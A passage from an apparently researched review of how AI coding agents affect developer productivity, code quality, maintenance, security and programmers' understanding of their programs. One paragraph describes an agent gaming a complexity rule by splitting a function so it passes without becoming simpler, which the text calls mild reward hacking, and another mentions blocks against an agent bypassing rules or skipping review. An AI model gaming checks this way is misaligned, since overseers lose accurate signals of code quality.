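Pipeline Mag describes a later version with more than 500,000 developers, which attributes to the tools a larger rise in commits, 240%, but the same 30% rise in releases. These developers chose to adopt the tools, perhaps because they had a lot to build. Matching on past activity and checking for earlier differences in trend reduces the resulting bias but can't remove it.

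Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. If A times as much arrives and people put in the same effort as before, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what arrives, and σ measures how easily more of it can make up for missing human effort. If σ is 1/2, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − θ + θ/A), which is Brooks's arithmetic with θ in place of f. As A grows without limit, the result approaches 1/(1 − θ), as before.

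Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is only 0.25. The limit is then the cube root of 1/(1 − θ), so at θ = 9/10 unlimited code would multiply the next stage's output by about 2.15, compared with a factor of 10 under Brooks's argument.

The difference arises partly because Brooks lets programmers spend the time they save on the rest of the work, whereas this formula holds effort at later stages constant. Demirer and colleagues call that assumption a significant simplification, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied did move people to review. The model also assigns no value to AI output that needs human review until a person reviews it. It can estimate the burden of reviewing everything, but it can't test whether everything needs reviewing.

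The model makes the reply to Brooks more exact by showing that a tool loses less of its gain when it acts nearer to the finished product. Completion helps only with lines of code, so five later stages dilute its benefit, and it raised releases by about 10%. Agents that produce entire pull requests have only two later stages to dilute theirs. This fits the larger effect of all the tools together, though three tools would probably have a larger effect than one anyway.

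Sources disagree about whether AI will also speed up the remaining stages. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of sudden change, describes software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argues that greater capability alone will not overcome the resistance of the outer layers, deciding and delivering. The difference between completion and agents counts somewhat against that argument, because agents have already taken over steps that people used to do, but it is not evidence either way about deciding what to build.

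More releases also don't mean more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, which may be where the useful additions are.

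### How the results fit together

These studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent halves the time a programmer spends coding, and that coding is a third of the job. The programmer's output rises by 20%, since 1 / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1.2. If only half the team uses the agent, the team's average output rises by 10%. If the one person who approves changes can handle only 5% more of them, the firm ships 5% more. A trial would correctly show that coding tasks take 50% less time, while an economist with the firm's records would correctly find a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

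Output figures can miss some of the time AI saves. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, suggests that engineers may spend it on extra testing or tidying old code, which isn't counted as output. The figures can also overstate the gain, because some of the extra output may come from longer hours. Scientific American describes studies in which developers with AI released more software but also worked longer. If output and hours both rise by 14%, output per hour stays the same.

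Estimates based on time saved will overstate the benefit when people use agents to write code for things they previously considered not worth doing. When an agent answers the librarian's question about how many of last winter's loans fell due on a closed day, it may save ten hours of counting, but nobody would have spent ten hours on that question, so the answer is worth less than ten hours' pay. METR's developers said that agents had changed which tasks they chose to do.

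The slowdown in METR's 2025 study is harder, though not impossible, to reconcile with the field studies from the same period. The developers in the study were experts working on code they knew, and AI tends to help less experienced people more. Average productivity across a workforce can therefore rise even if AI slows down the most expert developers on their own projects.

### Consequences for the three descriptions

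The results from firms favour the autocomplete view of how companies work. If a person has to read and approve what the tool writes, output can grow only as fast as people can read, and reviewing did become the constraint. But "autocomplete" is a poor name for agents, which raised pull requests by 23%, compared with an insignificant 5% for completion and chat. That difference is large enough to change what a firm's engineers do all day.

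No one has measured a productivity gain large enough to support the view that English is the next programming language. In "No Silver Bullet", Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold improvement in productivity. These firms' records show nothing close to that for finished work. Agents are still new to most firms, so this comparison may be premature. But Fortran programmers became more productive partly because they could stop reading machine code. These firms don't treat agents as compilers, whatever their engineers call them, and have people spend more time than before reading AI-written code.

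On the view that agents are a new way of building software, the delay occurs because firms have changed how they produce code but not how they review it. In Chen and Stratton's simulations, as Woodruff reports them, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These numbers depend on the model and on five years of extrapolation, and they don't show that firms could speed up review that much without letting more faults through.

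### An experiment without an AI-free group

METR has proposed several ways to deal with developers' refusal to work without AI. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials, or give everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold a task. It could also assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none, but then the keenest AI users would be even less willing to take part.

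Even with full cooperation, the comparison would have a problem. Willison quotes one of the people behind METR's first trial, who points out that long experience with AI may make programmers worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then grow even if the AI hadn't improved.

Firms need that comparison less, because few are considering giving up AI. They need to know how much better agents would add to the ones they have, and whether their review process would cancel out the gain. Researchers could test both at once with about 200 teams, all of which would keep their present agents. They would randomly choose half the teams to get the next generation of agents six months early. In a separate random draw, they would choose half the teams to merge low-risk changes based on tests and a gradual release to users, without anyone reading the code.

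Before either lottery, the software's users would list and rank what they want from each team over the next year, so that programmers couldn't choose the tasks that suit the agents. At the end, the researchers would measure how much of its list each team had delivered per hour of work, giving more weight to higher-ranked items and counting time spent on later repairs as work.

The experiment would need about 200 teams of five, or 1,000 people. METR's estimate for its 47 new developers had an interval 24 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to 6 points would take roughly 16 times as many people, or about 750.

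If better agents helped only the teams with lighter review, that would mean human reading limits output and the construction view is right about where the gain lies. If they helped both groups equally, review would matter less than Chen and Stratton's results suggest. If the teams with lighter review merged far more code but lost the benefit to later repairs, that would support the people who insist that a programmer has to read what the tool proposes. If better agents helped neither group, the remaining limit would probably be the difficulty of deciding what the program should be, which Brooks identified in 1986.

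## Quality, upkeep and security of the resulting software

People or agents will have to fix, update and secure any code that agents add to a program for as long as people use the program. Extra code is a gain only if that work takes less time than the agents saved, so the quality of the code matters as much as the amount.

Researchers measure that state in several ways:

- A defect is a fault in what the program does, such as the library's crash on December loans.
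- Complexity is how hard the code is to follow. The studies below use a score called cognitive complexity, which gives each branch or loop one point, plus another for every branch or loop it sits inside. Three `if` statements in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Nested inside one another, they score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.
- Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines, so that whoever corrects one copy has to find the rest.
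- Warnings come from static analysis, in which a tool reads the code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. Some are false alarms.
- A failed deployment is a release that needs immediate repair once people are using it.
- A security flaw lets somebody read or do something that the program should have prevented.

A good score on one measure is weak evidence of a good score on the others. The `due_date` function that fixes only the December case has a complexity of 1, contains no duplicated code and would probably trigger no warning, yet it crashes on 31 January.

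### Speed and complexity in public projects

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) followed public GitHub projects month by month from January 2024 to November 2025. They dated each project's adoption of agents from its first agent-written pull request and kept only projects with at least ten such requests. Of these, 401 showed no trace of earlier use of an AI editor, while 117 had configuration files from an editor such as Cursor. They matched the projects with others in the same language that had been similarly active, then compared how the two groups changed, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms.

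*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) had already used nearly the same method on 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. These are the average changes after adoption. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

| | Adopted Cursor | Adopted agents, no earlier AI editor | Adopted agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
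| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Duplicated lines | +7%* | +8%* | −1%* |

Only the projects in the middle column stayed faster. They added about three times as many lines as expected in the first month and were still well above expectations six months later. Projects that adopted Cursor had a similar burst, but it lasted only two months.

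The data are too thin to conclude that agents add nothing for people who already have an AI editor. With 117 projects and only 73 for comparison, the standard error is wide enough that the true effect could be anywhere from about 35% fewer lines to 36% more. Those projects were also more popular, with over five times as many stars (GitHub's bookmarks) on average, and a busy project may be slower to merge anyone's changes.

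The most consistent result is that complexity rose in all three groups. However, the agents can't have caused all of the rise in the last column, because complexity in those projects was already higher than expected two months before the first agent-written pull request. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness.

A program's total complexity also increases as the program gets bigger. He and colleagues used a second statistical model to separate the effect of growth from Cursor's other effects. Projects with Cursor were about 9% more complex than projects growing in the same way without it, but had no significant difference in warnings. So most of the extra warnings came from having more code, and the code itself was somewhat harder to follow. He and colleagues suggest that training may reward passing tests over readability. For example, a test of `due_date` gives the same result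 whether or not the function's `if` statements are nested.

The extra complexity probably didn't end the burst of speed by itself. He and colleagues find that more complex projects produce less code later, but they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit. They think many developers got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects were still faster than expected in months when someone was still editing their instructions for Cursor, although people may also edit those instructions more in busy months.

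### Whether other people can change the code

A complexity score measures only indirectly how hard code is to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by having people change code. In late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other volunteers, who had to add another feature without AI. Nearly all the participants were professional developers.

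| | Original code written with AI | Original code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the second feature | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Quality score afterwards, out of 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The interval for the first ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and Borg and colleagues calculate that they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The one warning sign was that 55% of the people who inherited AI-assisted code made an overcomplicated function worse, compared with 31% of the others.

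The experiment is the best direct evidence that AI-assisted code need not be a burden to the next programmer, but it tested only one small change, made soon after the code was written, and the code predates the widespread use of agents. It also shows that an average can mislead. One participant let the AI generate code freely and added 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 in that group. The result had the second-highest quality score of the first round. About 90% of the extra lines were comments, tests and a large styling library, which are fairly easy to read individually, but someone has to keep them all up to date.

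That problem takes years to show. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, which works through one feature on a Mac application, argues that internal quality lets development continue "rather than collapse under its own weight".

### Failed releases and broken builds

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, reversing the previous year's finding, but still with lower stability. DORA counts a team as unstable if a large share of its releases need immediate intervention or exist only to repair an earlier release (*Let's talk about LLMs*). Because these are shares, a team can't become unstable on this measure just by releasing more often.

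All of this is self-reported. DORA, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), claims only that of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses more AI "will report" more instability. Respondents who used more AI also reported better code, which is odd given the increase in failed releases. The reports of better code deserve less trust than the reports of failures, because people can misjudge quality for months but tend to notice when a release has to be withdrawn. In METR's trial, developers misjudged even their own speed.

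DORA also found no evidence for the common argument that instability hardly matters because teams with AI can repair things so fast. Unstable teams still had worse products and more burnout. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster.

More dramatic numbers are in circulation. 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, takes two from a later DORA report on returns from AI: 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents per month. If both described the same teams, the number of pull requests must have changed by a factor of

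1.6 / 3.42 ≈ 0.47.

It fell by more than half, although the same report describes teams getting more done. The two figures may come from different teams or be averaged differently, but they shouldn't be quoted together as one finding.

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses data recorded automatically from 28.7 million runs of its build-and-test service during four weeks of September 2025. On the main branch, the shared version that teams release from, 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. CircleCI recommends 90%. For a team that makes five changes a day, a drop from 90% to 70% means 1.5 failures a day instead of 0.5. If each failure takes an hour to repair, the team spends an extra hour a day on repairs, or about 250 hours a year.

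CircleCI, which sells tools for this problem, blames AI, but it has no record of which changes AI wrote. It compares one year with another, and much else changed between them. A failed run also usually means that a check worked, not that users received faulty software, so a team that adds stricter tests will see more failures while its product improves. Typical recovery time rose 13% to 72 minutes across all branches, but on the main branch it fell slightly, to 59 minutes.

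DORA can't isolate AI as the cause either, because companies that press hardest for speed may adopt the most AI and also cause the most software failures. The two reports make it likely that software delivery was less stable in 2025 than before, and plausible that AI contributed.

### Security flaws in generated code

Suppose the library's website lets visitors look up a book by typing its title. The quick way is to paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. If someone types a fragment of database language instead of a title, the database will run it and may return the list of members. The safe way is to send the typed text separately from the command, so the database never runs it. Both versions pass an ordinary test, such as a search for *Middlemarch*.

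In July 2025 the security company Veracode published results for more than 100 models on 80 short coding tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. The models wrote the unsafe one 45% of the time overall, with rates above 70% in Java and between 38% and 45% in Python, C# and JavaScript. Newer and larger models were better at writing working code but no better at writing safe code.

Veracode's 45% isn't the rate for ordinary code, because the company chose tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. Veracode also sells security checks, and the models it tested are several generations old. The figure's main limitation is that it doesn't include a comparison with people. In some of the earlier experiments reviewed by He and colleagues, developers with an assistant wrote less secure code, while in others they wrote more secure code.

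Real products have had more basic security flaws. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its founder said he hadn't written a line of its code. Within days, the security firm Wiz got into its database using a key that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see which records, but Moltbook's database had none. Wiz could read private messages, some 35,000 email addresses, and about 1.5 million access tokens, which let a program act as a given agent. Moltbook's makers fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it.

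People were leaving databases open long before language models, so one case doesn't show that vibe coding causes more breaches. It does show that trying out a product can miss a security flaw, because the site worked and nobody using it normally would have noticed that the rules were absent. Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js failed in much the same way, with no test for what happened when a guard was missing.

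The same models can also find such flaws when asked. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in two weeks in the Firefox browser, which specialists have been searching for flaws for two decades. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high-severity. Claude also drafted fixes, which people checked.

So a model may write a flaw while building a feature and spot it in the next session because its task is now to find flaws. A developer who publishes generated code without a separate security review is leaving out an easy and fairly effective step that attackers will take. Mandiant (2026), Google's security-response firm, reports that during 2026 attackers went from asking chatbots for advice to having agents plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

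### Twice the code at twice the upkeep

James Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, an essay from May 2026, reduces the worry about upkeep to a multiplication:

upkeep added = amount of new code × upkeep per unit of code.

If an agent doubles the amount of code written each month and that code takes twice as much effort to maintain, each month's work adds four times as much upkeep as before. If the code is as easy to maintain as a person's, it still adds twice as much. For each month's work to add no more upkeep than before, the code has to take half as much effort to maintain.

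Shore supposes that each month of coding leads to ten days of upkeep in the following year and five days in every year after that. These figures are his guess at what a crowd of developers would say, and he invites readers to change them. With the agent, a month's output would need 2 × 20 = 40 days of upkeep in its first year. Twelve such months would need 480 days, but a programmer works only about 250 days a year, so the programmer would have to slow down or leave things broken.

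In Shore's spreadsheet, a team without AI spends more than half its time on upkeep after 31 months. At month 36 he gives it the agent that doubles both quantities. Its output of new features jumps, returns to its earlier level about five months later, and then falls below what the team would have produced without the agent. Giving up the agent doesn't help much, because the team still has to maintain the code.

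The arithmetic is right, so everything depends on what one puts into it. Nobody has measured upkeep per unit directly, but Borg and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea. When the original author was used to working with AI, their model puts the time for the next change somewhere between 46% less and 33% more than for code written without AI. Even at the favourable end, twice as much code would need

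2 × 0.54 = 1.08

times the work. Better code alone seems unlikely to meet Shore's condition, at least with the tools of 2024.

Counting added lines also overstates how much a program grows, because some new code replaces old code. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that Claude Code had written everything he merged in the previous thirty days, which came to 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. The program grew by only 2,000 lines, but a company that counts lines added would have recorded twenty times that. Shore's calculation should use the code that remains after deletions, although Cherny is not a typical user and rewriting code has its own risks.

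The biggest gap in the sum is that agents can do upkeep too. Duke, in *Just aim the cannon correctly*, accepts each of Shore's claims and rejects only the final step. If agents make upkeep r times as fast, the added burden is

(amount × upkeep per unit) / r,

and the pessimistic case of 2 × 2 breaks even at r = 4. Shore mentions this possibility himself. There are examples of it. In an interview that Anthropic published, Cherny describes how Claude Fable spent days measuring and improving the system that builds and tests Anthropic's code, and cut a typical run from about 18 minutes to 6. But an agent can only take over upkeep to the extent that someone can tell whether its repairs are right, and a run's length is unusually easy to measure.

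### Stricter checks on code that nobody reads

Cherny's higher standard for code Claude wrote is meant to keep it maintainable as well as correct. The list Willison quotes includes tests, security reviews, many lint rules (automatic bans on particular ways of writing code) and automatic refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Cherny warns that code written without these measures can become messy and hard to maintain.

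Tune (2026) gives an example of such a rule in *Code Quality Foundations for AI-assisted Codebases*. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers label the kind of value each name holds, so that the compiler can report an error if text appears where a date belongs. The label `any` turns this check off for that name. Tune found that Claude Code used `any` often, and banned the label. He also adds blocks that stop the agent from bypassing the rules or skipping the review.

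An agent can follow thousands of these rules, which a human programmer would resent. The checks also return results while the agent is still working. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Quality*, calls them "back-pressure" and wants them throughout the agent's loop, because anything left for a final review joins a queue that moves only as fast as people can review.

An agent can satisfy code-quality rules without making the code simpler. If a rule rejects any function with a complexity above 15, an agent that has written one scoring 30 can split it into two that pass. All the same conditions remain, and a reader now has to keep both functions in mind. This is a mild form of reward hacking. Rules like this also don't check whether the program does the right thing. Bun's worst regressions came from code that compiled and looked fine.

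If AI coding assistants are a new way of building software, the checks are the part people keep. Most teams think of these as tests of behaviour, but a program can pass all of them while becoming steadily harder to change. If people stop reading code, the checks also have to cover its internal quality, or agents will have to cope with whatever code they have produced.

It isn't known how well this works. The top 5% of teams in CircleCI's data increased activity on their main branch by 26%, while the median team's fell by 7%, so some teams can absorb more change. CircleCI credits the top teams' checks, but those teams may just have been better. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company's monthly merged changes more than doubled, which led it to change its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases, and to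 automate some maintenance.

A more radical answer to Shore is to discard the code and rewrite it. Willison thinks agents have made upkeep less daunting for small projects, such as a script that controls a household device, because the owner can always start again. This may work less well for larger programs, given Shore's own figures. He assumes that code needs ten days of upkeep in its first year and five in each later year, presumably because the worst faults turn up early. A team that rewrites its program every year would therefore need ten days of upkeep every year. Rewriting saves upkeep only if the new version is smaller or has fewer faults, or if nobody repairs the old one in the meantime. Those conditions may well hold for the household script, but a payroll program has to be right every month, including the first month after a rewrite.

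### The missing years

The studies of public projects report effects for about six months after adoption. Borg and colleagues tested one change, and CircleCI's report covers four weeks. Shore's model runs for ten years, but these sources have no data on the later years, which matter most to his argument because upkeep builds up over time.

All of these observations also predate the better agents of the winter of 2025–26. Large amounts of agent-written code went into business software only in 2026, and the oldest of it is about a year old. Even DORA's 2025 survey mostly covered earlier tools, since 61% of respondents had never used an agent. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, reports that Google has stopped running the survey, so it won't have a direct successor, though the questions are public and someone else could ask them.

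To learn whether agent-written code costs more to maintain, a company would have to record which lines an agent wrote and whether anyone read them before they went into use. For several years, it would also have to log the hours and computing that people and agents spend fixing those lines, the bugs that reach users, and the security holes that outsiders find. It would need the same figures for code that people wrote for similar purposes. Many companies already have most of this data in their version histories and bug reports, but they usually lack a reliable record of who or what wrote each line. That is hard to reconstruct later, especially once an agent has edited a person's code or a person has edited an agent's.

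## Whether anyone understands the program

A company can know who wrote every line of a program and still have no employee who knows why the lines are there. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge a theory of the program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he treats it as the real product of programming and the code and documents as secondary. On that view, a team could accept a hundred correct changes from an agent and understand its program less after each one.

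### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur borrows the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of some activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who had the theory of the library's lending program could:

- explain how the program corresponds to the library, including which facts about lending it leaves out;
- say why each part is as it is, such as why a book lent on 31 January is due on 28 February and not in early March;
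- work out how a new demand fits in, for example whether one-week laptop loans need new code or only a new setting.

Naur's main evidence is the story of a compiler that group A wrote and group B had to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B had the full code, long design documents and A's advice. In several major cases, B still proposed patches to the compiler that "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". The compiler already had facilities for the job, and the documents discussed them at length. A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

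To extend a program well, someone has to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that written criteria can't capture such resemblances, any more than they can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so documents can't fully convey the theory. New programmers have to work closely with people who already have that theory, much as music students learn by playing under supervision.

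In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when they want a change that nobody can handle intelligently. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory. Naur calls this "strictly impossible" from documents alone, but then makes the milder, more defensible claim that it is costly at best and may produce a different theory that clashes with the code.

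Naur would rather have the new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh, because they would learn the problem by solving it themselves. Chad Fowler's idea of regenerating programs sounds similar, and agents have made rewriting much less work. But if an agent rewrites the lending program, the library's staff know no more than before.

### The argument that models can't replace programmers

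Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, uses Naur to argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can work effectively on a large program without a theory of it.
2. People get the theory by working on the program, and can't get it from the code or documents.
3. A language model learns from text that other people's work produced, and doesn't do the work.
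4. So a model has no theory of a program, even if it seems to answer questions about one.
5. So models can't replace programmers.

The third step describes training but leaves out the agent loop. An agent is working on the lending program itself when it looks through the code, tries a December loan, sees it fail and revises its guess about the cause.

The fourth step is also doubtful. Dave calls the appearance of a theory an illusion, but Naur defines a theory by what its holder can do and explain, so those abilities are the evidence for it. The claim that nobody can put the theory into rules doesn't rule out models either. Computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone having written down the criteria. Researchers have found that even a small model can represent some of what a program does.

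A defender could reply that, by Naur's definition, only humans can have theories. That supports the fourth step but not the fifth, because a machine without a "theory" might still make good changes.

codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, disputes the second step, placing theory partly in code, documents and organisations. The essay finds models "inhumanly good" at following its traces through a program. But it also compares them to group B, which had all the information and didn't know which parts of it mattered.

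### Agents that start again each session

The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts Naur's main point and thinks agents can build theories. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he points out that agents' logs are full of guesses about how a system works, followed by attempts to confirm or disprove them. He concedes that these theories may be local, good enough for one change as long as nobody stacks too many such changes.

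He runs two or three agents at once and rejects about 80% of their work at a glance, mostly because it doesn't fit his understanding of the whole system. About half of the rest ends up in a pull request. These are one engineer's estimates from around the time of GPT-5.4, and newer agents may do better.

Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that an agent loses its theory of the program when the session ends, so each new session is like reviving a dead program.

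One remedy is to store notes. In an example from *Skill Issue* (2026), the notes for a JetBrains software library contain a list of its main modules and interfaces and advice to read the full error message before changing code. Such notes help an agent navigate the code, but the evidence that stored guidance improves results is weak. In *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), stored guidance changed the average share of requirements that agents met by less than one percentage point. That benchmark tested general guidance, so notes on one program's history might help more.

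Agents also might not write the notes themselves. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents that were training other models consulted stored notes 18 to 60 times per run, depending on the task. They had instructions for adding new notes but never added any. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports, from a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, that the developers themselves now write down knowledge they used to keep in their heads so that agents can use it.

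A note can record that the library's committee didn't want a January loan to run into March. But group B also had good documents and still had trouble recognising which passage mattered for the change at hand.

A longer context is another possibility. In *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, Sweigart (2025) thought that models couldn't comprehend large production systems because the biggest contexts held only a couple of hundred thousand tokens. Naur describes an industrial monitoring system of 200,000 lines, which would need about two million tokens at roughly ten tokens per line. A context that large would still give the agent only the text, which group B also had. Goedecke suggests a context that covers weeks of changes. It could include the discussions in which people rejected other designs, which would make the agent more like a member of group A.

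The agent could also reread the whole program. Naur advises against revival partly because it is slow and frustrating, but an agent can read a program in minutes. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke says that people at large companies revive abandoned systems all the time and that he has done so himself, starting with one path through the program and branching out. He adds that nobody fully understands a very large system, and that such systems have too many quirks to rewrite from scratch. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) objects that Goedecke misreads Naur on whether a theory can be recovered.

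Agents can re-read a program with little effort, which answers Naur's worry about the effort of rebuilding a theory, but not the worry that the new theory will differ from the old one. A person who takes over a program for years forms a new theory once, while an agent may form a different one in every session. In one session it might treat the rule for 31 January as part of how the program handles dates, and in another as part of how it handles loans. Each time, it could add working code that fits its current theory, and after fifty sessions the lending program might look like group B's compiler did after ten years.

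### Teams that can only ask the model

Even if agents remember and understand a program, the people responsible for it may not. In *The Tower Keeps Rising*, Ronacher (2026) argues that inconvenience used to keep teams in agreement. A programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask questions, and both might discover they no longer agreed about how it worked. Now one person can ask an agent to add a login method, another to add caching, and a third to rebuild the database, without any of them talking to the others. Each change may be reasonable, and the program may keep growing long after the team has lost its shared understanding of it.

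Ronacher admits, in a version that Willison (2026) quotes, that much of the old slowness was waste. Teams can also arrange to talk without that slowness, but now they have to remember to, whereas before they couldn't change the storage code without talking.

Willison (2026) also quotes an imagined scene by Florian Herrengt, in which a team is on its fourth attempt to fix the same bug. Someone asks the person who worked on the feature where the data comes from. The person replies, "I don't know. Let me ask Claude." They watch Claude's answer scroll past, and neither can tell whether it is true. The scene is an illustration, so it doesn't show how many teams work like this.

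The problem is worse in larger groups. According to an article that Fowler recommends, one team can make almost anything work with agents because its members share a mental model and sit together, but two hundred people can't work that way.

### Cognitive debt

Many programmers call this problem "cognitive debt", meaning the gap between what a person or team understands about a program and what they need to understand to work on it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) takes a similar definition from an earlier review and traces the term's history. Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 for immature code that programmers ship to save time but that makes more work for them later. Kosmyna and colleagues then used "cognitive debt" in a study of essay writing, in which people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity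 in brain recordings and felt the least ownership of their essays.

The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey applied the term to software teams. Storey (2026) describes students who, seven or eight weeks into building a product, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Hurried teams had this problem long before agents existed, so the case is a better illustration of the problem than of AI's part in it.

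Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before release, and that teams should record why the change was made. Recording the reasons isn't enough by itself because, as Storey notes elsewhere, a team can document its intentions well and still not understand the program.

Under this definition, the debt shrinks if agents handle all the upkeep, because people need to understand less, even though nobody has learned anything. If the agents then encounter a fault they can't fix, people need to understand the program again, and the debt grows suddenly.

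### Trials of learning and understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. All had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for programs that do several things at once, and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One group could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

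Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them.

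Results within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
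| Repeatedly had it check or debug their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions. Still, asking about the code afterwards plausibly helps, and it takes only a few minutes.

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, since agents demand less thought than a chat. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a better first version, and did so faster, but did much worse on questions about their own code.

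All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions worked equally well, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is shaky because a student who got equally far without the agent was probably a stronger programmer, although the researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz.

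Oertel and colleagues studied 35 participants, including professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers planted errors in all three pieces of code, and the participants looked for them without AI.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
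| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved about ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching each time a programmer returned to the code, so it would take about 20 returns to cancel the saving. This estimate leaves out the extra errors people missed, which could matter far more, and assumes that the difference in search time stays the same. People said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code, and that advantage would fade as they forgot. On the other hand, these were single functions, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs. One participant, who admitted to stopping as soon as the tests passed, called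 that "a problem for my future self."

Oertel and colleagues review two smaller experiments that found no clear effect of AI on comprehension, but with 15 and 21 participants, these could easily have missed one.

The trials cover an hour or two, while skills develop over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to gain skill more slowly, except those who had made it onto teams for elite contests. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, but its results fit those of the trials, in which how people used AI seemed to matter.

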